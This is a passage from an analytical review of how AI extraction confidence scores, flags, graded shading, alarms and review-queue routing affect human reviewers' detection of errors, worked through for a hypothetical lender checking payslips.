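| Similar to the training documents | 60.0% | 0.94 | 0.031 | 45% | 94.5% |
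| Notices of large shareholdings | 77.2% | 0.61 | 0.193 | 34% | 81.9% |
| Registrations of foreign agents | 86.4% | 0.78 | 0.354 | 16% | 97.7% |

On the shareholding notices, a confidence threshold of 0.9 would leave 18% of the unflagged values wrong, compared with 5.5% on familiar documents. It would flag 66% of all fields and catch about 73% of the errors, which is little better than the 66% expected from flagging the same number of fields at random.

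The registrations had the worst calibration error, but their scores were too low. By the published figures, values that scored below 0.5 were still right about 78% of the time. Reviewers would waste hours checking correct values in the registrations and miss errors in the shareholding notices. The ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, so a lender should also ask about that.

A very low ECE can also be meaningless. Harikrishnan and colleagues separately score whether their system has found the right place on the page. In one test, only 1.9% of its locations were right. Its location score still had an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.98, mostly because it gave nearly everything a low score. A lender using it could have accepted about 1% of the fields.

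Repairing the location score took only about 120 labelled fields from the new kind of document. Its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.91 on the shareholding notices and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the registrations. A lender that starts to receive payslips from a new payroll provider could label a similar number of fields before it trusts the old threshold.

Accuracy at the same confidence threshold can vary even within one type of document. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the government of Bangladesh uses to copy handwritten land registers. Pages get a quick check if every field has a confidence score of at least 0.99, and a full review otherwise. Of the 2,702 test pages that qualified for a quick check, only 19 contained an error. But in five of the 15 villages, fewer than 99% of these pages were error-free,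 and in the worst village only 96% were. Three of the five villages had fewer than 60 such pages, so chance may explain part of the shortfall.

Munim and colleagues also chose the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on 14 other villages. On the test villages, it gave 98.7%. They recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of the pages that received a quick check.

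Such audits need large samples because, as Lonkar proves, the error rate could still be above zero even after a check finds no errors. As a rule of thumb, if *n* values are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. A $0.50 check on an income is worth making if more than 0.25% of the unflagged incomes are wrong. To show that the rate is lower than that, the lender would need to check about 1,200 unflagged incomes and find no errors, but its 1,000 files contain only about 940.

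### Why wrong values get high scores

The scores in the land-register system work unusually well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.97 for individual fields. Most of the errors are misread digits. In one sample, 11 of the 12 wrong register numbers had a single wrong digit. When a digit could be read as either of two similar ones, the model divides its probability between them, so that token gets a low probability. Munim and colleagues therefore use the lowest token probability in the field. The probability of the first token was close to useless on the register's index pages, because the misread digit often came later in the field.

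Other errors don't involve any low-probability tokens. The most worrying for a lender occur when the software reads text correctly but from the wrong place. Suppose a couple apply for a mortgage together and the software enters the co-borrower's net pay of 3,940 as the main applicant's. As with the year-to-date figure, every digit is right, so there is no reason for a score based on token probabilities or OCR quality to be low. The two most important inputs to Kumar's combined score measure how closely the OCR text near a value matches it, and the co-borrower's pay would match perfectly.

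Harikrishnan and colleagues measured this weakness indirectly. Some fields in their documents had another field of the same type, such as two people's incomes on one form. The scores separated right from wrong values less well for these fields in all six test settings, where AUROC was 0.05 to 0.13 lower. Lonkar gives two more financial examples, an amount that moves from the debit column to the credit column and a tax amount attached to the wrong invoice.

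A second group of errors looks right because language models are good at producing plausible text. When Kumar asked a model to fill a fixed list of fields, it tended to invent believable values for fields that were missing or ambiguous. If a February payslip has no pay date, for instance, the model might supply 28 February, which fits the rest of the payslip and would pass a format check. Harikrishnan and colleagues found too few invented values in their data to study, so figures copied correctly from the wrong place may be the bigger problem with newer models.

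Running the extraction again doesn't reveal a mistake if the model repeats it each time. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied this with answers to general-knowledge questions. For each answer, they had the model write 20 more to the same question and calculated how often these contradicted each claim in the original, ignoring any that didn't mention the claim. Five annotators then checked 2,000 of the claims against outside sources.

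| Answers that contradicted the claim | Claims | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 20% | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 20% to 39% | 122 | 36.1% |
| 40% to 59% | 66 | 47.0% |
| 60% to 79% | 81 | 72.8% |
| 80% or more | 169 | 87.6% |

The share of wrong claims rises at every step, so contradictions are a good guide to errors. But the first group is so large that it contains about 91 of the 373 wrong claims, or 24%. If a screen flagged every claim that at least half of the answers contradicted, 78% of its flags would be correct, compared with 20% for the hypothetical lender. It would still catch only 61% of the errors, almost the same share as the lender's flags catch.

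Measuring uncertainty by comparing a model's repeated answers gives the lowest uncertainty to a false claim that appears in every answer. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues hoped that the model's internal activity might reveal signs of uncertainty that its text doesn't, so they trained a small add-on to predict uncertainty from that activity. The add-on ranked claims better than the other methods they tried, but 6.3% were wrong among the 40% of claims it rated least uncertain.

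They also warn that someone who reads a partly highlighted answer may assume somebody has checked the rest. They advise designers to avoid any visual convention that implies this, which would rule out the green fields in UiPath and the Thomson Reuters tax tool. The warning is reasonable, but they didn't test it on readers.

### What people do with better-calibrated scores

People should act more sensibly when the probabilities they see are better calibrated. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this with rain forecasts and loans in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* They trained a neural network for each task and compared its original probabilities with recalibrated ones. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, with almost no change in accuracy.

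In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people played loan officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they would be to approve the loan, saw the system's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay, and could then revise their rating. They gained or lost up to 10 cents per loan. Participants in both experiments learned the outcome after each case.

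Recalibration had no clear effect on how much people trusted the system. The correlation between the displayed probabilities and people's ratings also barely changed, rising marginally for rain and falling slightly for loans.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems. A correlation mostly measures whether people approve more loans when the probability is higher, and recalibration preserves the order of the probabilities. Someone who saw "90%" instead of "80%" might approve too many loans overall and still have the same correlation. Nizri and colleagues didn't report whether recalibration led to better decisions.

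Adjusting the displayed probabilities to offset how people misjudge them did raise the correlation. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If people react to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, a system can show an 80% chance as 90%. In both experiments, people's ratings followed these adjusted numbers more closely than the plain recalibrated ones. Part of the increase may come from the adjusted numbers being more spread out, which tends to raise a correlation.

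Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that people's final answers in several tasks were more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it really was, according to Nizri and colleagues' summary. That makes sense where people reject too much good advice. On a review screen, where 98% of the values are already right, the danger is instead that reviewers accept the wrong ones, and inflated scores would probably make that worse.

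Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that people followed an overconfident AI too often and an underconfident one too rarely, and had trouble noticing that the confidence was wrong. Telling them about the miscalibration helped them notice it, but also made them distrust the AI and reject good advice. A lender that knows its scores are too high should therefore correct them instead of adding a warning.

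The two results are compatible. Whether inflated confidence helps depends on which mistake people would otherwise make more often, and calibration doesn't settle that.

### When a calibrated score points the wrong way

According to *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023), a score can be calibrated on average but still mislead people once they combine it with their own impression of a case.

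| Score | Reviewer's first impression | Values | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | Looks normal | 90 | 85 | 94% |
| 0.9 | Looks odd | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | Looks normal | 60 | 44 | 73% |
| 0.7 | Looks odd | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 90 of the 100 values scored 0.9 are right, as are 70 of the 100 scored 0.7. Yet among the values that look odd, those with the higher score are less likely to be right. This could easily happen on a payslip, where a faint but correct value may look odd and score 0.7, while an odd-looking value that scores 0.9 because it is clearly printed may well be a year-to-date figure extracted by mistake. A reviewer who trusts the high score over a first impression will accept the values that most need checking.

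Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez show that the problem disappears if the scores are aligned with people's own confidence, so that when a person's impression is the same, a higher score never means a less reliable prediction. One way to do this is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of human confidence. In the example, the ten odd-looking values with a score of 0.9 would get 0.5 instead.

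*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with about 700 people who played a card game with an AI's help. They did better when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and recalibrating the scores to improve that alignment also improved their results. This is difficult for a lender because its software has no measure of the reviewer's impression. The lender could ask reviewers to rate a sample of values before they see the scores, then look for fields where a high score and a low rating often coincide with an error.

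### Do better scores cure narrowing?

Flags may cause reviewers to miss errors by drawing their attention away from the unflagged fields. Better scores would leave fewer errors in those fields, but reviewers may also check them less once they learn that the flags are good. The table shows how these two effects combine for the lender's 400 errors. In every case, reviewers find 92% of the flagged errors, as people did in the dictation experiment. The share of unflagged errors they find differs by column.

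| Flag recall | Errors left unflagged | Total missed if reviewers find 71% of them | Total missed if they find 50% | Total missed if they find none |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 160 | 66 | 99 | 179 |
| 80% | 80 | 49 | 66 | 106 |
| 90% | 40 | 40 | 49 | 69 |
| 95% | 20 | 36 | 40 | 50 |

Without flags, the reviewers would miss about 74 errors. With flags, raising recall from 60% to 80% cuts the number missed from 66 to 49 if reviewers check the unflagged fields as carefully as before. If their detection rate in those fields falls to 50%, the number missed returns to about 66. Once recall passes about 88%, reviewers miss fewer errors with flags than without them, even if they ignore every unflagged field. This is a special case of the break-even rule.

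The detection rate may fall as recall improves. In the search experiment by Moher and colleagues, accurate marks made people stop too soon, and the remaining errors would also be rarer. At 60% recall, a reviewer sees a confidently wrong value about once every six files. At 90% recall with the same number of flags, that would drop to once every 25. But Zheng's radiologists did best with the most accurate marks, so reviewers may become more likely to miss each unflagged error while the total number of missed errors still falls.

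The hypothetical lender may have to flag far more than 6% of its fields to catch 90% of its errors. The land-register system sent 97% of the wrong pages to full review, but it had to send 47% of all pages there. On familiar documents, a threshold of 0.9 on Harikrishnan and colleagues' scores would catch about 94% of the errors and flag 55% of the fields. Those extractions contained many more errors than the lender's, so they needed more flags, but neither result shows that flagging 6% would be enough for the lender.

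Better scores would probably also change which errors reviewers miss. Misread digits are the easiest errors to detect with a score, so they would be flagged first. A larger share of the remaining errors would come from extracting the wrong figure, such as the co-borrower's income or the year-to-date pay. These errors are expensive, and a quick comparison with the page may not reveal them. So a lender could halve the number of confidently wrong values and save much less than half of what they cost.

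Recalibration that doesn't change the ranking of the scores does even less for narrowing, because the same errors can be flagged as before. Telling people the software's accuracy did harm in the mammogram experiment, and displaying a correctly calibrated 99% beside a value could do the same.

Nobody seems to have measured how reviewers' checking changes as scores improve. Munim and colleagues timed four operators, who worked about three times as fast with the system as by typing. On index pages, 59 of 60 checked drafts were right, compared with 56 of 60 typed ones. But only 32 of the checks were quick ones, and at the system's usual error rate those 32 drafts would contain about 0.2 wrong pages. The study therefore couldn't show whether an operator who confirms pages with one key would notice an error. Munim and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether reviewers start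 accepting drafts without looking after longer use. A lender that installs better scores could measure how checking changes by planting a few known errors in unflagged fields before the change, and again some months later.

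## Graded scores compared with yes-or-no flags

A flag reduces a confidence score to a yes or a no. Reviewers might miss errors in unflagged fields because of this lost detail, rather than because they are shown confidence in any form. A graded display would keep more of the detail by using numbers or shades of colour to show how doubtful each value is. Graded displays have helped people search images, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help reviewers catch wrong values that have high confidence scores.

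### What a threshold discards

Suppose the hypothetical lender flags every field that scores below 0.90, and its scores are well calibrated. A value scored 0.91 has a 9% chance of being wrong, and a value scored 0.999 has a 0.1% chance. The first is 90 times as likely to be wrong, but neither is flagged, so they look the same to a reviewer. A value scored 0.89 turns yellow, though it is only slightly more likely to be wrong than the one scored 0.91.

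The lender has 18,800 unflagged fields, which contain 160 errors. If 800 of those fields score about 0.91 and the rest average 0.995, the 800 contain about 72 of the errors. Yes-or-no flags don't show which fields these are. Reviewers who saw the scores could check all 800 for $400 and find up to 45% of the errors that the flags miss.

The lender could get the same result by raising its threshold and flagging 2,000 fields. But a graded display also lets reviewers combine the score with what they notice themselves. If wrong values look odd to a reviewer ten times as often as right ones do, then an odd-looking value has ten times the odds of error that its score implies.

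| What the screen shows | Chance of an error | Chance of an error if the value looks odd |
|---|---:|---:|
| A score of 0.91 | 9% | 50% |
| A score of 0.999 | 0.1% | 1% |
| No flag | 0.85% | 8% |

A reviewer who sees only yes-or-no flags has to treat both odd-looking values as 8% risks, which is far too low for one and too high for the other. The calculation assumes that the score and the reviewer's impression are independent evidence, but on a payslip they often aren't. A smudged digit looks odd and also lowers the score, so multiplying by ten would count the smudge twice.

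### Shading in visual search

Three laboratory experiments with 12 to 15 people each tested whether the extra information in a graded score helps. On each trial, people saw six patches of coloured dots and picked the one that looked most like a target, whose dots tended towards red. They then rated how sure they were that it was a target. A simulated detection system had evidence about each patch that was independent of the colours. In the yes-or-no version, the system drew a grey ring around every patch whose evidence was above a threshold, which marked 90% of targets and 10% of the other patches. In the graded version, it drew a turquoise ring around all six patches, with a stronger colour for patches that were more likely to be targets.

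People distinguished targets better with graded rings than with yes-or-no flags, and took no longer. The researchers had predicted this with a simulation, which added the colour evidence for each patch to the system's evidence and reported a target if the highest total passed a cut-off. For the yes-or-no version, they replaced the system's evidence with zero below a threshold and one fixed value above it. If the system's evidence for a fairly red patch fell just below the threshold, it added nothing to the total, whereas in the graded version the colour and system evidence together could pass the cut-off. The graded version performed better at every signal strength they tried.

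In the second experiment, targets appeared in either half or a tenth of the displays. The advantage of grading was smaller and less certain than in the first experiment, and grading did not reduce the usual rise in misses when targets were rare.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried shading only the items above the threshold. This still worked better than plain marks, and shading the other items too added only about 1% to the AUROC, which could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing people which marked items deserve the most attention. That would help the lender's reviewers sort the 240 flagged errors from the 960 false flags, but it wouldn't help them find the 160 unflagged errors. Attentional narrowing was also unlikely to have much effect in these experiments, because people had only six patches to look at.

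In one experiment from *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016), 41 people searched a grid of 100 handwritten digits for every 2. A weak simulated classifier either darkened each digit in proportion to its estimated chance of being a 2 or made each digit either dark or pale. People found more of the 2s when the darkness was graded.

The researchers then had people look for a McDonald's restaurant in satellite photographs. A neural network trained on such images estimated the probability of a restaurant at each place. The graded display tinted the image a stronger red where the probability was higher, and the yes-or-no display drew red boxes where the probability exceeded 0.5. Two experiments with 90 people each included images without a restaurant, so people could give up searching and miss a restaurant that was there.

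| When people learned that a click was wrong | Found with no highlights | Found with boxes | Found with graded tint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediately, and could try again | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Only after submitting an answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |

The tint had some drawbacks. In the experiment with immediate feedback, people spent 11.3 seconds on images without a restaurant when they saw the tint, compared with 9.6 seconds when they saw boxes. In the other experiment, both kinds of highlighting led people to report more restaurants that weren't there. Once Kneusel and Mozer took those false reports into account, the advantage of tint over boxes was only marginally significant.

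Restaurants that the network had scored below 0.5 got no box. In the experiment with immediate feedback, people found more of these with the tint than with boxes or no highlights. This is the most direct evidence that grading can help with items a threshold would leave unmarked. But people were no worse at finding unboxed restaurants when other restaurants were boxed than they were on plain images, so the tint wasn't correcting a narrowing of attention caused by boxes.

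The result also groups together all scores below 0.5, even though a restaurant scored 0.4 gets a visible tint and one scored 0.01 gets almost none. Shading on a loan screen could draw attention to a wrong employer name scored 0.91, but a wrong year-to-date gross pay scored 0.999 would look as safe as any correct value.

### Alarms with several levels

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a graded warning called a likelihood alarm, which indicates how probable a problem is. Participants had to track a target while monitoring a display of four numbers. The alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

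Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarms with one, two and three levels of alert. Forty-four students did arithmetic for a simulated chemical plant while a system checked containers for faults. When an alert appeared, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, which they could not inspect. All three systems gave alerts for the same 68 containers in every 100, and the students knew how often each kind of alert was right.

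| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were right | Number acted on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with more alert levels made fewer unnecessary repairs, but they didn't clearly miss fewer faults. Based on the averages in the table, students ignored about 13 of the 29 correct alerts with one level, 12 with two and 9 with three. With about 15 students per group, this difference could be due to chance. Wiczorek and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people acted on 70% of single-level alarms. With two levels, they acted on 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the yellow ones.

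The students with three alert levels seem to have acted on red and amber but treated yellow like the green all-clear light, even though about six of the 34 yellow alerts were correct. On a loan screen, reviewers might skip pale yellow fields as well as the ones they already skip.

If people turn several levels into two anyway, a single well-chosen threshold may work as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this by adding a one-level alarm that went off less often. The alarm itself missed more events than the others did, but people using it missed the fewest of any group, apparently because they took its warnings more seriously.

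The container task doesn't show that a lender should cut its flags. The students had to guess whether an alert was right, whereas a reviewer can easily check a weak warning against the payslip. The container systems also caught nearly all the faults at their lowest alert level, so almost none occurred while the light was green. In the lender's files, 40% of the errors are in unflagged fields, and dividing the flagged fields into red, amber and yellow wouldn't help reviewers find those errors.

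### Scores for answers, steps and words

Designers who show confidence scores for AI-written text must also choose how much text each score covers. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked 208 people in two experiments to rate several displays of an AI's answer beside its source. Participants most liked the version that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green, preferring it to versions that coloured only the parts scoring below 0.5 or printed the numbers. They also said it made the answer easier to check than plain text did.

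Displaying the scores also increased people's trust, even though about half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong. Do and colleagues measured people's opinions rather than how many errors they found, so their result can't show that full colouring makes people better checkers. A lender that asked its reviewers which screen they preferred would likewise not learn which one helps them find more errors.

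Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured what people did. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four answers were right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

- a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step
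- red shading on individual words, with exact numbers on hovering and a threshold that people could adjust

Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the internet before deciding.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Final answers right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No clear difference | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 32% | 65% |
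| Words | 73% | No clear difference | 65% |

Word shading made people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% on right answers and from 52% to 57% on wrong ones. There were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about the parts it left pale. Some participants used it to decide what to check, while others called it visual noise.

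The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking without changing agreement. People who saw it clicked fewer links and searched the internet on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group shown no uncertainty information. They may have used the scores instead of looking things up. A review screen that split a field's score into parts for character quality, location and format could cause the same problem, because a reviewer might study those numbers rather than open the payslip.

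None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. The questions were hard even for people who looked things up, and the researchers deliberately used uncalibrated scores like those in current products. The three displays also differed in how they looked and where their scores came from, so the size of the scored pieces may not explain all the differences. Nobody saw yes-or-no flags, so the experiment can't show whether a threshold would have worked better or worse than shading.

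### What exactly is doubtful?

In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people read AI-written biographies and explanations and highlighted whatever seemed doubtful. They marked single words, whole sentences, longer passages and relationships between statements. For example, one reader noticed a conflict between two dates in a text. One sentence described people observing something in 1054, and a later one gave 1968 as the date of its first detection.

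The most expensive errors on a loan file are often figures put in the wrong field. When year-to-date gross pay appears as monthly gross pay, the doubt is about whether the figure belongs in that field, and a darker shade on the figure doesn't show the reviewer that.

Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, a system that lists doubtful points in order of priority and explains what might be wrong with each. They tested it on 18 people, who each checked one text with U-Lens and another in which every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. They could make five checks per text. With the labels, they spent an average of 1.75 checks on statements that turned out to contain no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements about the checked statements were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this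 difference could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that a graded display can leave people with too many doubtful items and no clear idea of what to check. It can't show how much U-Lens's explanations contributed, because U-Lens also differs from the labels in other ways.

Even with the doubts ranked and explained, several participants said they read the unmarked text less carefully or might overlook errors in it. One said of a wrong sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues didn't count the errors people missed in unmarked text, so these comments are their study's only evidence of this problem.

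### Would shading work on a loan screen?

Many extraction systems give almost every value a score near 1, so shading by score shows little difference between values. If the colour runs evenly from white at 1 to full red at 0, a value scored 0.91 gets 9% of full red and a value scored 0.999 gets 0.1%, and both will look white. Vertanen and Kristensson's graded underlining had this limitation, and people still seemed to miss more of the errors with scores above 0.9.

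Even good confidence scores can cluster near 0 and 1, which would make shading based on them look much like a yes-or-no flag. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* describes a model that uses wearable sensors to detect movements such as getting out of bed. Its probabilities were close to calibrated, but most were near 0 or 1.

A different colour scale could spread out the high scores. For example, each equal step in colour could represent a tenfold change in the chance of an error, from 0.01% (white) to 100% (full red). A value scored 0.91 would then get about 74% of full red, and one scored 0.999 would get 25%. But most of the screen would turn pink, including thousands of correct values, and reviewers might soon ignore the colour.

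Results from visual search also may not apply to reading. Shading a photograph shows people where to look, and they can often recognise the target once they look there. A review screen already lists every field, and the slow part is comparing a value with the document to decide whether it is the right figure. Shading doesn't make that easier, but it could help a reviewer choose which values to check when there isn't time to check them all.

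Printing the number avoids faint colours but can suggest more precision than the score has. A reviewer may assume that a field marked 97% is safer than one marked 94%, though the order could easily reverse with a different model or type of document. Some participants in the medical experiment complained that they didn't know how the system had worked out its certainty, or noticed that it didn't match the quality of the answers. False precision is worst at the top of the scale, where most extracted values are. If an audit of 300 values scored 0.999 found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, rather than the 0.1% that the score implies.

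## Showing scores compared with only routing on them

A lender can use confidence scores only for routing. The score determines which values a person checks but never appears on the screen as a number, colour or flag.

### Five policies

A lender has five main options:

- Review everything without scores.
- Review everything with scores or flags on the screen.
- Send only low-scoring values to reviewers, and show them the scores.
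- Send the same low-scoring values to reviewers, but hide the scores.
- Have reviewers judge every value first, and show the scores afterwards.

The table applies these policies to the hypothetical lender's 20,000 fields, using a cost of $0.50 a check and the detection rates from the dictation experiment. For the last row, suppose reviewers recheck the flagged fields and find half of the errors they missed there the first time.

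| Policy | Checks | Cost | Errors missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything, no scores | 20,000 | $10,000 | 74 |
| Everything, flags shown | 20,000 | $10,000 | 66 |
| Flagged fields only, flags shown | 1,200 | $600 | 179 |
| Flagged fields only, scores hidden | 1,200 | $600 | 206 |
| Everything, then flags shown | 21,200 | $10,600 | 52 |

Routing cuts the checking to 6% of the fields, but it leaves all 160 wrong values that have high confidence scores in the records, however careful the reviewers are. If reviewers find 81% of the 240 errors in their queue, they miss about 46 more. Reviewing every field without scores costs $9,400 more than routing and catches about 131 more errors, or about $72 for each additional error. Spending that much is worthwhile to correct an income but not an address line.

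If reviewers see the full screen with flags but check only the flagged fields, the second policy has the same effect as the third, routing, and they miss the same 179 errors.

Delayed scores do best in the table, but they are also the most expensive, and the result depends on reviewers making a careful first pass. In the eye-tracking work that Kunar cites, people who knew that marks would appear looked at less of the image beforehand. If the same effect lowered the lender's first-pass detection rates by five percentage points, reviewers would miss about 66 errors, the same as with flags shown from the start.

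### What a queue gives away

Even when the scores are hidden, reviewers who know how the queue works know that every value in it scored below the threshold. Other reviewers will probably guess this, because one in five of the queued values is wrong. Showing the scores would only show them which of these values are the most doubtful.

This may be an advantage. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when people know that an AI has passed a case to them. Participants decided whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Most don't, because wind or heat sets off the camera. The AI sorted the easy images and deferred the rest, about 1%, to people, which would cut a month's work from roughly 300 hours to three.

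The researchers gave 198 people 80 deferred images each. With 20 of the images, people saw a message saying the AI had deferred. With another 20 they saw the AI's prediction, with 20 they saw both, and with the last 20 they saw neither. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly half. They published the accuracy for two of the four conditions, and the accuracy for the other two can be calculated from their averages.

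| Message with the image | People's accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message made people expect a hard image and concentrate more, although they didn't record how long people took.

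The predictions did harm because the images the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Seeing a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by only 5.1 points, since most already agreed with it. On the images the AI got wrong, people were close to guessing, and seeing its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points.

In a lender's queue, by contrast, 80% of flagged values are right. If showing the values had the same two effects there, it would raise overall accuracy by about 2.3 points. But a reviewer with the payslip needs little help to confirm a right value, so most of that gain might disappear while the harm on the wrong values remained. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. They also gave the survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti images. Both did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but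 the other effects differed.

The order of a queue can also reveal a hidden score. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, studied fingerprint examiners who use software to search a database for similar prints, then compare each print on the resulting list with the one from the crime scene. The researchers gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of 15 prints as part of their normal casework and changed the position of the true match. The position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled out the true match or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to choose a wrong print if it was near the top, even when the right one was further down.

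This is evidence for shuffling such lists, because experts can infer from a ranking which candidates the software rated highest, even if they never see a score. Putting the lowest-scoring extractions first, as Box suggests, would have a similar effect in a lender's queue, because reviewers would learn that later values are more likely to be correct and might check them less carefully. But if reviewers run out of time on a shuffled queue, some of the most doubtful values go unchecked. A lender should probably shuffle its queue if it can finish it every day, and otherwise keep the doubtful values at the front.

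To hide completely which values the software flagged, the lender has to mix in unflagged values that it would otherwise have accepted without review. Adding one random unflagged value for each flagged one would double the queue to 2,400 values and cost another $600. The added values would contain about ten errors, and reviewers would find about eight of them.

But mixing would also lower the error rate in the queue from 20% to about 10%, and the laboratory experiment on cancers showed that rarer targets are easier to miss. If the detection rate for flagged errors fell by more than about 3.5 points, the additional flagged errors reviewers missed would outnumber the errors they found among the added values. Mixing is therefore hard to justify by the errors it catches, though the added values can also serve as an audit.

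### Hiding the value as well

The best condition in the wildlife experiment hid both the AI's answer and its confidence. A review screen can also hide the software's value by highlighting a doubtful field, leaving it empty and asking the reviewer to fill it in from the document. The reviewer then can't anchor on that value.

Some products already work this way. According to *Transcription Quality Assurance* (2026), a help page from the document-processing company Hyperscience, people type in a field's contents both when they handle doubtful fields and when they audit the software. Another Hyperscience help page, *Field consistently goes to Supervision even though text is legible* (2024), explains that table borders or extra printed text inside the area assigned to a field can lower its score. People therefore receive some fields that look clear, and if they don't know why, they may conclude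 that the queue is full of false alarms.

Typing introduces new mistakes. The research assistant in the ultrasound study filled in 98.4% of fields correctly. At that rate, the lender's reviewers would get about 19 of their 1,200 queued fields wrong, compared with the 46 errors they would miss if they checked visible values at an 81% detection rate. To reduce the 19 further, the software can apply the delayed display one field at a time, showing its own value after the reviewer has typed one and prompting a second look only if the two differ.

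The comparison can't catch an error that the software and the reviewer both make. If the software extracts the year-to-date gross pay instead of the monthly figure, and the screen shows only a small crop around it, the reviewer will type the same wrong figure and the two values will match. The reviewer needs to see the whole payslip and find the monthly figure on it.

Empty fields can also mislead people about what the document contains. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients admitted to hospital with severe breathing problems. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each illness needed its own treatment. An AI scored each illness separately, so this is one of the few experiments in which people saw some of a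 system's outputs for a case while others were missing.

Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. One group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that would probably do harm. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and included a few correct ones so that the selection wasn't perfect. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. The table covers only the illnesses for which the AI's prediction was on the list to be withheld.

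| What clinicians saw for that illness | Right treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI at all | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians who saw the message still left more illnesses untreated than they had without the AI. They did so even though they had ticked a box to confirm that the AI might or might not have predicted the illness. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean there was no diagnosis, or that the predictions still on screen drew their attention to the other illnesses.

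The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference. In a rough comparison, missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had. The group with AI experience contained more physicians, so that experience may not be the reason for the smaller rise.

If the software leaves the bonus field on a loan screen empty because it couldn't read the figure, and the fields around it are full, a reviewer may assume that the payslip shows no bonus. The screen should therefore distinguish "not read" from "not on the document", and ask the reviewer to enter a zero if there is no bonus.

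### Does the score still help after routing?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared showing people an AI's probabilities with using them only for routing. People judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false and could look things up online, while the AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. The researchers recalibrated its probabilities so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely were true.

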